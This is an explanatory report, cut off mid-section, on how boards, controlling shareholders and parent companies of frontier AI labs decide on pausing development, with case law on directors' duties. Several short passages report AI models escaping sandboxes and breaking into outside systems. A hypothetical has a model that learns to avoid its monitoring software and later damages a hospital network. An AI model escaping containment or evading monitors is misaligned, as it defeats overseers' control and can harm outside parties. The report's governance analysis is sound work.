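# How boards and parent companies of frontier AI labs decide whether to pause development

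## Who decides inside an AI company, and what a pause is

A frontier lab is an organisation that trains AI models that are among the most capable available. Few of these labs are independent. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, the lab behind the Grok models belongs to the rocket company SpaceX, and OpenAI's commercial business sits under a nonprofit foundation. At Anthropic, which sold shares to the public in November 2026, a small group of trustees chooses most of the board. When someone inside a lab thinks work on a model should stop, the power to stop it may lie with a research manager, the chief executive, the board of directors, or someone outside the lab who holds most of the votes. Ordinary company law, which predates language models, settles much of who has that power.

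### Shareholders, directors and executives

In a typical company, shareholders elect the board of directors, usually with one vote per share. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and it approves the largest decisions, such as a merger. Executives run the business day to day, which in an AI company includes deciding which models to train, on how many chips, and when to sell them. Most directors work part-time and many sit on several boards, so they leave detailed work to committees and rely on the executives for much of what they know about the company.

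Shareholders exert control mainly by choosing directors. A shareholder with 60% of the votes has no authority, as a shareholder, to order engineers to end a training run, but can replace the directors, who can replace the chief executive, who can give the order. A controlling shareholder (a person or body with enough votes to decide who sits on the board) seldom has to take these steps, because everyone involved knows how they would end. Directors owe the company fiduciary duties of loyalty and care, which limit how far they may follow the largest shareholder's wishes. Pressure from staff and investors can also override a board's formal authority. OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. A staff revolt and pressure from investors brought him back four days later, and most of the directors behind the dismissal left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic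 Goes Public*).

Under a dual-class structure, some shares carry more votes than others, usually so that founders can keep control after selling much of the company. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives each Class A share one vote and each Class B share ten, and lets Class B holders elect a majority of the board by themselves. In mid-October 2026, there were about 8.25 billion Class A shares and 5.33 billion Class B shares, according to SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026). Class B therefore made up 39% of the shares and 87% of the votes. Stock exchanges call a business a "controlled company" if one holder has most of the votes for directors, and they excuse it from some of the usual rules, including the rule that most directors be independent.

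### Labs inside something larger

A subsidiary is a separate legal company with its own directors, whom the parent company can choose because it owns enough of the subsidiary. The subsidiary's board can in principle refuse a plan, but the parent can then replace the board. A division is not a separate legal company and has no board. If a lab is a division, its head is an employee of the larger company, and the first directors above the lab also oversee the company's other businesses, such as advertising, warehouses or satellites.

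SpaceX acquired Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2026. In May, Musk announced that xAI "will be dissolved as a separate company" (Mint, *Elon Musk is dissolving his AI company. What that means*), and in July it took the name SpaceXAI (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). SpaceX now reports its AI business as a segment of the group. That segment brought in $7.56 billion of the group's $14.6 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026 (IBTimes UK, *SpaceX Rockets Past Estimates and Fuels AI Hype*). If SpaceX's directors were asked to approve a long halt to AI work, they would be deciding whether to halt work in a business that brings in about half of the group's revenue.

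OpenAI and Anthropic each give a role in decisions to a mission guardian, a body outside investors' control that can put the company's public purpose before profit. Both are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. According to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), shareholders generally dislike this form because it gives the board more power than it gives them.

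A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, is supposed to oversee OpenAI's business. Stokel-Walker writes that it holds only 26% of the equity, but according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, it appoints every director of the business and can replace them at any time. Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the business's board, so they are overseeing a board they belong to.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust picks four of the company's seven directors. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes it as a "purpose trust", which trustees run for a purpose, whereas most trusts exist to benefit particular people. The seven co-founders have 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors, through a company that holds a single special share. The trustees cannot directly dismiss the chief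 executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They would have to work through the directors they choose, like any other controlling holder.

### Existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The second kind includes outcomes that people would survive, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overturn.

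Anthropic has warned that the technology it builds could one day cure cancer or kill up to 8 billion people, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. The two main worries are that people might use a model to do something terrible, such as designing a biological weapon, and that a system more capable than its makers might pursue goals they never intended and resist correction. Research on alignment, the effort to make systems behave as people intend, is meant to prevent the second outcome. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, doubt that alignment would be enough. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) summarises a post in which they argued that even a fully aligned system could slip out of human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand.

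Events in 2026 gave the argument some support. In July OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, reports that around 700 agents took part and that OpenAI took a week to realise its own models were responsible. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had reached outside systems after a testing partner left an internet connection on, though it found no evidence that they deliberately tried to escape human oversight. These security breaches were very far from extinction, but containment failed at two leading developers and, in OpenAI's case, an outsider noticed first.

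### Four decisions that share a name

A pause is a deliberate stop for safety reasons. Press reports use the word for at least four decisions, which differ in cost and are usually made by different people.

The kind of pause that made headlines in 2026 was stopping a training run. Training is the long computation that produces a model. In pre-training the model learns to predict text, and in later reinforcement learning it attempts tasks and receives a score for each attempt. Stopping a run leaves expensive chips idle or frees them for other work, and customers notice nothing at first. Executives usually make the decision, often on the advice of research and security staff. Anthropic delayed pre-training a new base model for more than a month to strengthen its defences against theft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*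 (2026). This postponed the start of a run rather than interrupting one, and Anthropic said it was unrelated to any security incident.

OpenAI's pauses followed incidents. Heath (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI gave two reasons in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*: the Hugging Face breach, and early signs that a coming model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattack skills in its safety framework. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards, and who decides. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August. It paused again in late September after an agent in training got online and reached an outside chatbot, then resumed with internet access cut off (Business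 Standard, *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*).

So far, someone has usually had to make the case for stopping. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, which would shift the burden to those who want to continue.

The decision with the most written procedure is whether to withhold a model that the company has already built and paid for. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee sits above them. It may halt a release "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release," under terms that Delaware's attorney general obtained and that Transformer's *What you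 need to know about the OpenAI restructure* quotes. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for information had slowed a release on many other occasions. The public does not know which models these were or what worried the committee.

A company can also release a model to some people and not others. Anthropic's prospectus allows for delaying a release, restricting access, or keeping a model from general use, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026).

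Restricting internal use gets less attention. A company may still use a model that no customer can reach to write code or run experiments, with access to valuable systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) separates research in sandboxes, practical use by employees, and outside release, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. Research and security executives would normally decide whether to restrict internal use, and outsiders can see less of that decision. OpenAI writes only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the foundation's committee. Not For Private Gain adds that OpenAI has an older framework that applies to models in internal use and a newer one that deals largely with models it has deployed externally. OpenAI wrote the newer one to comply with Californian and European rules, and it faces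 penalties in California if it falls short of that framework.

A company that halted a whole programme would build no successor model, reassign the team, and cancel or resell its computing contracts. The board should make this decision because it changes what business the company is in, and if there is a controlling shareholder, a halt could hardly happen without that person's consent. No frontier lab is known to have halted a programme for safety reasons. The closest thing to a promise to do so is a clause in OpenAI's charter, under which the company would stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that this commitment still stands and to explain how it would carry it out.

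For any of these decisions, naming someone who can order a pause leaves many questions unanswered. Sharma, who advises on AI standards and has written a book on AI and boards, wants companies to write down what evidence triggers a pause, what must change before work restarts, and who can override the pause. Sharma also wants any override recorded before the release goes ahead. If the chief executive alone decides when a pause ends, the chief executive has most of the power, even when someone else started the pause.

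### The main developers

The table shows who owns each lab and who could stop its work. Entries describe the position in late 2026 unless an earlier year appears in brackets.

| Lab | Owner | Legal form | Decisive votes | Stated power to stop work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | Unit of Google, a subsidiary of a listed company | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, just over half between them (2025) | Internal council recommends whether projects proceed (2024) |
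| Meta's AI labs | Meta Platforms | Division of a listed company | Mark Zuckerberg, about 60% | Senior executives, under a company framework (2025) |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | SpaceX | In-house business of a listed Texas corporation | Elon Musk, more than 82% | Management, under Musk as chief executive and chairman |
| Microsoft AI | Microsoft | Division of a listed company | No controlling holder (2025) | Executives, under a company framework (2025) |
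| Amazon's AI labs | Amazon | Division of a listed company | No controlling holder (2025) | Executives, under a company framework (2025) |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation (26%), investors and staff | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit | OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and removes all directors | Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release |
| Anthropic | Public shareholders, founders, staff and business partners | Listed public benefit corporation | Trust elects four of seven directors; founders hold 50.1% of general votes | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and trust must approve some risk reports |
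| Qwen | Alibaba | Unit of a listed Cayman Islands company | Alibaba Partnership, a group of senior managers who can nominate most directors (2025) | None published (2025) |

The figure for Musk comes from The Standard's *Musk discloses 48.4pc stake in SpaceX in regulatory filing* (2026). Zuckerberg holds 60% of the votes with about 13% of the shares, according to *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX* (2026). Microsoft and Amazon have no shareholder with comparable voting power. Their directors answer to many dispersed shareholders, so a chief executive who wanted to pause would have no single owner to persuade, or to rely on for protection if the share price fell.

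The powers in the last column vary greatly in strength. A company framework is a policy, and the company that wrote it can usually rewrite it. Under one such policy, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Sharma explains, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement on risk. The decision needs approval from both the board and the trust only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the danger other developers already pose. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, found no explicit requirement in Anthropic's prospectus to defer to the board on releasing a dangerous model.

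OpenAI's committee has more secure authority, because its power to halt a release appears in a memorandum with California's attorney general. But as of September 2026, OpenAI had not written that power into its main safety framework, last updated in April 2025.

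## What the law asks of directors who consider a pause

A director who votes to stop or continue a training run may later have to defend that vote in court. Delaware law matters most because Anthropic, OpenAI's for-profit company and a large share of America's listed companies are incorporated there. Shareholder disputes in Delaware go first to the Court of Chancery, where specialist judges decide cases without a jury, and then on appeal to the Delaware Supreme Court. SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, so Texas law applies to its directors.

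Delaware's company statute has no rule for when a board should stop a dangerous project. A court reviewing a board's decision about a pause would reason from earlier disputes over car factories, classified ads, ice cream and aircraft, in which judges worked out directors' duties.

### Whose interests directors serve

In 1916 Henry Ford stopped paying special dividends so that the Ford Motor Company could expand and cut the price of its cars. John and Horace Dodge, who owned a tenth of the shares, sued. In *Dodge v. Ford* (1919), the Michigan Supreme Court held that directors must run a business corporation primarily for its stockholders' profit, and it made the company pay out about $19 million. The court let the expansion go ahead, reasoning that judges are not business experts.

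Delaware's best-known case of this kind, *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark* (Chandler, 2010), concerned the classified-ads company craigslist. It had three shareholders: Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster, who together held a majority, and eBay, which held 28.4% and had launched a competing site. Newmark and Buckmaster wanted craigslist to keep serving its users with little concern for profit. They adopted a "rights plan", which made it very costly for eBay to buy more shares, and a share issue that diluted eBay's stake. Chandler, the judge, cancelled both measures. He held that directors who choose the for-profit form must try to increase the company's value for its stockholders, and that they cannot defend a policy that they admit has another aim.

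Chandler upheld a third measure, which staggered the directors' terms so that eBay could not elect a director by itself, according to Potter Anderson's *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*. He reviewed it under the lenient test that courts apply to ordinary business decisions. He had examined the other two measures more strictly because directors can use rights plans and share issues to serve themselves.

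Ford and the craigslist directors both said openly that shareholders' returns were not their goal, and both lost in court because of how they treated other shareholders' money or rights. Neither court told a company what to build or how fast to build it. A pause in training is a decision about what to build and how fast, so directors can defend it more easily than a withheld dividend.

Directors may also look after people who own no shares, but only if doing so has "rationally related benefits accruing to the stockholders." Laster (2024), in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, traces this condition to *Revlon*, a takeover case from 1986. The benefit can be indirect and distant. For example, a Delaware company may give money to charity if its directors reasonably think the gift will help the business. Laster adds that directors should consider a decision's effects on society, because a company that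 does profound harm becomes a pariah and cannot create lasting value. An AI company's board could easily link preventing harm to a benefit for stockholders. If its model helped someone shut down a power grid, the company could expect lawsuits, new regulation and the loss of its largest customers.

The condition becomes much stricter when a company is up for sale. Revlon's directors favoured one bidder partly because it promised to support the value of notes that Revlon had issued. The Delaware Supreme Court held that, once a sale for cash was inevitable, the directors had to get stockholders the best price. On that reasoning, the board of an ordinary AI company could not choose a lower cash offer over a higher one on the ground that the lower bidder had a better safety record.

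### What the business judgment rule protects

Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors acted on adequate information, without a personal stake, and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. A shareholder who cannot rebut that presumption will almost always lose, even if the decision turned out badly, and the judge will not consider whether another board would have chosen better.

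Laster distinguishes the standard of conduct, which describes what directors should do, from the standard of review, which courts use to decide whether directors are liable. Directors should try to maximise the company's value over the long run. But a judge who suspects that a six-month pause will reduce that value will still uphold the decision to pause if the board followed a proper process.

Boards can lose this protection by making decisions without informing themselves first. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union approved a sale of the company after a two-hour meeting, without reading the merger agreement. The Delaware Supreme Court found them grossly negligent, even though the sale price was far above the market price. Delaware then changed its statute so that a company's charter can free directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty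 or bad faith, so most serious suits against directors now allege one or the other.

A conflict of interest also removes the protection of the business judgment rule. If most of the directors who voted for a pause owned large stakes in a rival lab, they would have to prove that the decision was entirely fair to their own company. Directors who hold shares only in the company they serve do not have this conflict, since they lose money along with the other shareholders if the pause lowers the company's value.

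Judges defer partly because failed risks look foolish in hindsight. In *Joy v. North*, an older federal ruling that Laster quotes, the court gave another reason. Shareholders can spread their money across many companies, so they may prefer each company to take bold risks, since gains at some can offset losses at others. That argument fails for the kind of risk that might lead a lab to pause, because a catastrophe that hit the whole economy would damage all of a shareholder's investments at once.

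### Harm that falls outside the company

*McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* tested whether directors must consider the shares their stockholders own in other companies. James McRitchie owned stock in Meta, and most of Meta's public shares belonged to large institutions that also own stock in many other companies. He argued that Meta could raise its own profits by keeping people on its platforms in ways that spread misinformation or harmed teenagers, while the damage to the economy lowered the value of those investors' other holdings. He wanted Meta's directors to owe duties to shareholders as owners of whole portfolios. The board had pointed to $5 billion of spending on safety, and Meta spent $44 billion buying back its own shares in 2021.

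Laster dismissed the suit in April 2024. He held that Delaware directors owe duties to the corporation and to its stockholders as holders of that corporation's shares, and he found no sign in two centuries of case law that directors must also protect stockholders' other investments. He also doubted that McRitchie's rule would help the public. Investors who own several competing firms may gain if all of them produce less and charge more. Funds with stakes in several AI labs could favour a joint slowdown for that reason, whether or not it improved safety. The Delaware Supreme Court does not appear to have ruled on an appeal, and a reversal would be surprising because Laster relied on that court's precedents.

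The ruling limits how much a catastrophe counts towards a board's duty to pause. Suppose a lab is worth $500 billion, a training run has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that would destroy the company, and a pause that removed the risk would cost $10 billion. Continuing carries an expected loss to shareholders of $5 billion, so the pause would cost them more than it saved, even if the disaster would also kill millions of people who own no shares. Under the business judgment rule, no court would require the board to follow this calculation. The board could give weight to uncertainty, reputation and the threat of regulation, and decide to pause. But a shareholder could not use the deaths of outsiders, as such, to show that the board had a duty to pause.

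Laster would address harms of this kind through regulation. Company law supports regulation by forbidding directors to break the law for profit, even when the profit would exceed the fine. He also points out that founders can write different duties into a company's charter. A charter can limit the company to stated purposes, and a court can declare acts beyond those purposes void. By that reasoning, a lab's charter could bar it from training models above a certain capability until specified safeguards were in place.

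### The duty to watch for danger

Shareholders can also sue directors for failing to act. The oversight duty is named after *Caremark* (1996), a case about a health-care company that paid around $250 million after an investigation into illegal payments to doctors. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court described two ways to breach the duty, which *AI in the Boardroom* (Bafus, Bell and Grasso, 2026) sets out for directors. A board may have made no attempt to set up a system for reporting risks, or it may have set one up and then consciously ignored it, including the clear warnings, or "red flags", it produced. Either way, the plaintiff must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were neglecting their job.

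*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) is the case boards worry about. Blue Bell Creameries sold ice cream contaminated with listeria. Three people died, and a total recall nearly bankrupted the company, according to Dechert's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Caremark Claim* (2019). The plaintiff alleged that the board had no food safety committee and no process requiring managers to report contamination to it. Managers reported on "operational issues" and decided whether to mention safety. The Delaware Supreme Court held that this was not enough oversight for a risk that was "essential and mission critical," according to JD Supra, and let the suit proceed.

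A mission-critical risk is one that threatens the company's whole business. Food safety easily qualified at Blue Bell because, as the law firm Troutman notes, the company made only ice cream. Dangerous model behaviour would be an equally natural candidate at Anthropic, which sells little except access to its models. A plaintiff suing Amazon's directors would find that harder to show, because Amazon could lose its AI models and still have its shops and warehouses.

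Shareholders have sued Boeing's directors over this duty twice, with opposite results. After two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, the Court of Chancery let an oversight suit go forward, and it settled for $237.5 million and a long list of reforms, including a board committee on aerospace safety. Then in January 2024 a door plug blew off a 737 at about 15,000 feet because workers had taken out four bolts to make a repair and never put them back. Shareholders sued again, and the court dismissed the case in August 2026 (*In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, Zurn 2026).

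The directors' defence rested on the reforms. The board discussed aircraft safety at every meeting, and its safety committee met at least 23 times in two and a half years. The complaint listed reports to the board over 95 pages and called nearly all of them red flags. Zurn called them yellow flags at most. They described general difficulties that managers were already working on, such as inexperienced workers and faulty parts from a supplier. Many had nothing to do with missing bolts, and a red flag must point to something close to the harm that followed. A warning that someone might steal a lab's model would therefore do little to help a shareholder suing over a biological attack planned with the model's help.

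The plaintiffs also said that Boeing had set production targets it could not meet safely. Zurn replied that targets are business decisions, and that the company had delayed them when problems came up. Larkin, Bookout and Bannon (2026) go further in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*, crediting the board itself with agreeing to slow production for safety. In both accounts, past willingness to slow down helped protect the directors. An AI company's board that had occasionally paused development would have similar evidence to offer.

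Procedural rules create much of the difficulty for plaintiffs. The claim belongs to the company, so the company receives any damages, and shareholders must normally ask the board to sue. They can skip that step only by showing, with specific facts, that at least half of the directors could not judge the request fairly. In an oversight case, plaintiffs must usually show that those directors probably acted in bad faith, before they can question anyone under oath. They rely largely on internal documents that Delaware law lets shareholders request, and a careful board's documents tend to help the board. *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), which presents a leading corporate law firm's advice, calls a documented effort at oversight a "bulwark" against liability, though a board can make that effort and still judge a risk badly.

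Courts have let some oversight claims proceed. In January 2026 the Court of Chancery allowed one over sexual misconduct, as Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Ruling Could Encourage Toxic Culture Cleanup* (2026) reports. In July 2025 an $8 billion claim against Meta's directors and officers went to trial, perhaps the first oversight claim against a public company's director to do so, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog. The defendants settled on the second day. That claim rested on alleged breaches of a federal regulator's privacy order, so the plaintiffs could point to a legal obligation.

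An obligation of that kind matters because Delaware judges distinguish legal risk, the danger that the company is breaking a law, from business risk, the danger that a lawful plan goes wrong. Directors have no discretion to break the law, but they have a great deal over how much business risk to accept. Zurn's opinion quotes a 2022 ruling about the hacking of SolarWinds, a software company, in which the judge found that no Delaware court had ever imposed oversight liability for business risk alone. The same judge could imagine "an extreme hypothetical" in which one might. A board that knowingly accepted a serious chance of human extinction would be a strong candidate for that hypothetical, but nobody has tested the idea. Where a safety statute applies to the lab, a plaintiff can make the easier argument that the directors ignored the law.

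According to Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026), no Delaware court had applied the oversight duty to AI by mid-May 2026, and none appears to have done so since. Bafus and colleagues expect courts to extend the duty to AI where the technology is critical to the company, as they have begun to do with cybersecurity. Their main example is a 2021 decision about a data breach at the hotel group Marriott. The judge dismissed the suit but wrote that governance must evolve as cybersecurity risks become clear. Bafus and colleagues also expect the business judgment rule to protect strategic decisions about AI.

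In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery said that officers such as the chief executive also owe an oversight duty, within their own areas of responsibility. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) describes this extension of the duty as still debated. If it holds, an executive who deliberately kept a safety warning from the board could be personally liable even if the directors, who never saw the warning, were not.

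### What changes in a public benefit corporation

Section 365 of Delaware's company statute requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people the company materially affects. Those people's interests count in their own right, so a director doesn't have to show that protecting them will eventually be profitable. The duty also applies when the company is for sale, so the board could accept a lower offer from a more careful buyer.

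The statute gives directors little guidance on how to strike the balance. A director satisfies it by making an informed, disinterested decision that is "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." Few decisions by a functioning board would fail that test. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director without a conflict who gets the balance wrong has not acted in bad faith for the purposes of personal liability. Courts have had few cases in which to interpret the section.

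Only shareholders can enforce the directors' duty to balance interests. Under section 367, those suing must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Anthropic has been listed since November 2026, and 2% of its shares are worth far more than $2 million, so the $2 million threshold applies and many investors could meet it. Other people whose interests the directors must balance, such as someone who fears dying in an AI catastrophe, would have to buy enough shares to qualify or persuade an investor who already has them to sue.

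### Subsidiaries and British companies

In *Anadarko v. Panhandle* (1988), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors of a wholly owned subsidiary need only manage it in the best interests of the parent and the parent's shareholders. Panhandle Eastern, a gas company, had changed its contracts with its wholly owned subsidiary, Anadarko, to its own advantage shortly before it distributed Anadarko's shares to its stockholders. Anadarko sued after becoming independent, but the court ruled that Panhandle had owed no duty to Anadarko's future owners.

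A subsidiary's directors must still obey the law, and creditors' interests also matter if the subsidiary becomes insolvent. If it has even a few outside shareholders, the directors must consider their interests too. OpenAI's business has many outside shareholders, and its directors also follow a special rule on safety decisions.

DeepMind's original company, DeepMind Technologies, is British, so its directors owe their duties under the Companies Act 2006. Section 172 requires a director to act in the way that "he considers, in good faith," would most likely promote the company's success for the benefit of its members, meaning its shareholders. In doing so, the director must have regard to matters including long-term consequences, employees, the company's reputation, and the effect of its operations on the community and the environment, which Delaware law allows directors to consider but does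 not require. British directors still consider these matters in the course of serving the shareholders, and they need not give any of them a particular weight. A company can also adopt purposes other than its members' benefit, and its directors must then pursue those.

Section 173 adds a duty to exercise independent judgment. A director of a British subsidiary who carried out the parent's orders without thinking about them would breach it. In practice the duty gives less independence than it seems to, because the parent is the only shareholder whose benefit counts. Under the standard articles (the company's internal rules), shareholders with three-quarters of the votes can also order the directors to do something or refrain from it. Delaware shareholders don't have this power by default.

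### When a parent pays for its subsidiary's harm

A parent company's directors have a further reason to care about a subsidiary's safety if the parent may have to pay for an accident. A parent is normally not liable for a subsidiary's debts unless it has abused the subsidiary's separate legal status, for instance by using a shell company to commit fraud.

A parent company can still be liable for what it does itself. *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998) concerned the cost of cleaning up a polluted chemical plant in Michigan. The US Supreme Court held that a parent was not responsible under the federal clean-up law merely because it owned and supervised the company that ran the plant. It would be responsible if it had managed the plant's operations, particularly those involving waste. The court presumed that directors who sat on both boards were acting for the subsidiary when they dealt with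 its affairs. It sent the case back to examine more closely the role of a manager who worked only for the parent and had played a large part in the plant's environmental decisions.

British courts ask a similar question under the general law of negligence. In *Vedanta v. Lungowe* (2019), some 1,800 Zambian villagers sued a copper mine's owner and its British parent company, saying the mine had poisoned their water. The UK Supreme Court let the case go ahead in England. The court held that a parent may owe a duty of care to people its subsidiary harms if the parent takes over, supervises or advises on the relevant part of the business. A parent that publicly claims to supervise its subsidiaries may owe the duty even if it never does so. The companies later settled.

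Applied to AI, these rulings would give a parent company a reason to stay out of its subsidiary's safety decisions. A parent that writes the safety framework, reviews test results and approves each release would be more likely to be held liable for the subsidiary's model than one that left the lab alone. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon do not face this problem because their labs are divisions rather than separate companies, so a claim would fall on the whole business regardless.

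### A board stops a training run for six months

Suppose a lab is two months into a large training run. Its safety team reports that an early version of the model has learned to avoid the software that monitors it, and asks for six months to build better controls. The directors read the test results, question the heads of safety and research, and hear that the delay will cost about $4 billion in sales. They vote to stop the run. They record in the minutes their belief that, with an uncontrolled model, the company could face ruinous claims and lose its customers' trust.

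In an ordinary Delaware company, a shareholder lawsuit over the lost $4 billion would almost certainly fail, because the directors informed themselves, had nothing personal to gain, and tied the decision to the company's future. They would not have to prove that the model was dangerous, or that a six-month pause was better than a three-month one.

The case would be closer if the minutes recorded that the directors expected the pause to destroy the company but thought humanity's safety justified it. A plaintiff would then cite *eBay v. Newmark* against them. It is hard to imagine a judge ordering engineers to restart a run that the company's own safety team considered dangerous. Still, the directors would have given up their best defence for no practical benefit, and a competent lawyer would have warned them beforehand.

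Directors of a public benefit corporation could put in writing exactly what they thought a pause would mean for humanity, provided they had also considered the stockholders' financial interests. The statute would protect an informed decision to pause by directors without a conflict of interest, even if the company never recovered what the pause cost.

The directors of a wholly owned Delaware subsidiary could adopt the same resolution if they believed it served the parent. If the parent then told them to restart, they would have no ground under *Anadarko* for refusing unless the restart broke the law. They could argue or resign, but the parent could replace them, so it would control how long the six-month pause lasted.

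A British board would record how it had considered the long term, the community and the company's reputation, and a court would ask mainly whether the directors honestly believed that the pause would help the company succeed. If the company were a subsidiary and its parent objected to the pause, section 173 would require the directors to think the objection through before giving way. Doing so might delay a restart by days or weeks and would leave a record of their reasons.

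### A board refuses to stop

Now suppose the directors hear the same warning and vote to continue, with extra monitoring. Four months later the model gets out of its test environment and damages a hospital network. The company pays a large settlement, and its shareholders sue the directors.

Under the Boeing ruling, the directors of an ordinary Delaware company would probably win. They had a working reporting system and responded to the warning it produced. Their response was inadequate, but an inadequate response made in good faith does not breach the oversight duty. The plaintiffs' best argument would be that the warning closely matched the accident, which was not true in Boeing's case.

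The result would be different if the safety team had no route to the board and the directors had never asked for one, because the case would then look like *Marchand*. The directors would face the most legal risk if the company's lawyers had told them that continuing would break a safety statute and they had continued anyway to keep up with a rival. Delaware courts treat a knowing decision to break the law for profit as disloyal, and a company's charter cannot excuse it.

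In a public benefit corporation, large enough shareholders could also sue before any accident, claiming that the board had failed to balance the public's interests against profit, and ask the court to halt the run. To win, they would have to show that the directors were uninformed or conflicted, or that no sensible person could approve their decision. A board that could point to extra monitoring, and to a competitor close behind with weaker safeguards, would probably defeat the claim. Section 365 therefore helps directors who want to pause far more than it helps shareholders who want to force a pause.

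If a wholly owned subsidiary refuses to pause and its parent agrees, the subsidiary has no other shareholder to object on its behalf. The parent's shareholders could sue the parent's directors, who would have the same defences as Boeing's directors. The hospital could sue the subsidiary for negligence, and could also sue the parent if it had taken a direct part in running the subsidiary's safety work.

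A shareholder in a British company needs a court's permission to bring a claim on the company's behalf. In 2023 ClientEarth, an environmental charity that owned 27 shares in Shell, asked to sue the oil company's directors over their plans for climate change. The High Court refused. The judge held that the directors had to weigh many competing considerations, and that the charity had not shown their approach was outside the range of reasonable decisions. A shareholder who wanted to challenge a lab's refusal to pause would face the same objection, and experts agree less about the size of the risk from AI than about the risk from climate change.

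## What a parent company can do to its lab: Google and DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI lab, in January 2014. Over the next seven years, the lab's founders repeatedly sought a board that Google could not replace at will, which a wholly owned subsidiary normally lacks. They failed, and DeepMind has since become much less separate from Google.

Google could keep control of DeepMind without winning any argument about safety, because it paid for the lab's staff and computer chips, appointed its leaders, decided whom they reported to, and owned what they invented. Each of these powers would also matter if a lab wanted to pause and its parent did not.

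The fullest account of the negotiations is *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby's book about Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis* reports that Mallaby talked with Hassabis for more than thirty hours. The book probably reflects Hassabis's memory of the negotiations better than the Google executives' memories.

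### The terms of the sale

In 2013 DeepMind had no product and was funded by investors, including Elon Musk, who had put in about $8 million. Hassabis and his partners feared losing their independence, but a large owner could pay for years of research. Facebook was also interested in buying the company, which gave them some bargaining power. Google bought it for around $650 million, a price that made Hassabis's 21% stake worth roughly $135 million.

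The founders obtained two safety terms from Google: a ban on using DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes, and a commitment to set up an ethics board. Google never disclosed the board's members, according to Wikipedia's *Google DeepMind*.

In 2019 Hal Hodson reported in *1843*, a magazine from The Economist, that the two companies had also signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" that would give the ethics board control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI) DeepMind built. AGI usually means a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

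This was a large concession on paper, since Google had agreed to give up control of AGI, which DeepMind existed to build. But the agreement, as Hodson described it, depended on AGI arriving, and researchers disagree about what would count. Google could have maintained for years that no model qualified, while DeepMind trained more capable ones.

The agreement would also have been hard to enforce. If Google broke its promise, DeepMind would have had to sue its own parent, and Google could choose the directors who would decide whether to sue. The founders would have had a stronger position if they had signed the agreement personally, because they could then have sued without DeepMind's permission.

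Google let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks in April 2026, despite the promise about military use. By then, DeepMind's work had merged so fully with Google's that a term covering "DeepMind's technology" would have been hard to apply.

### A safety board that met once

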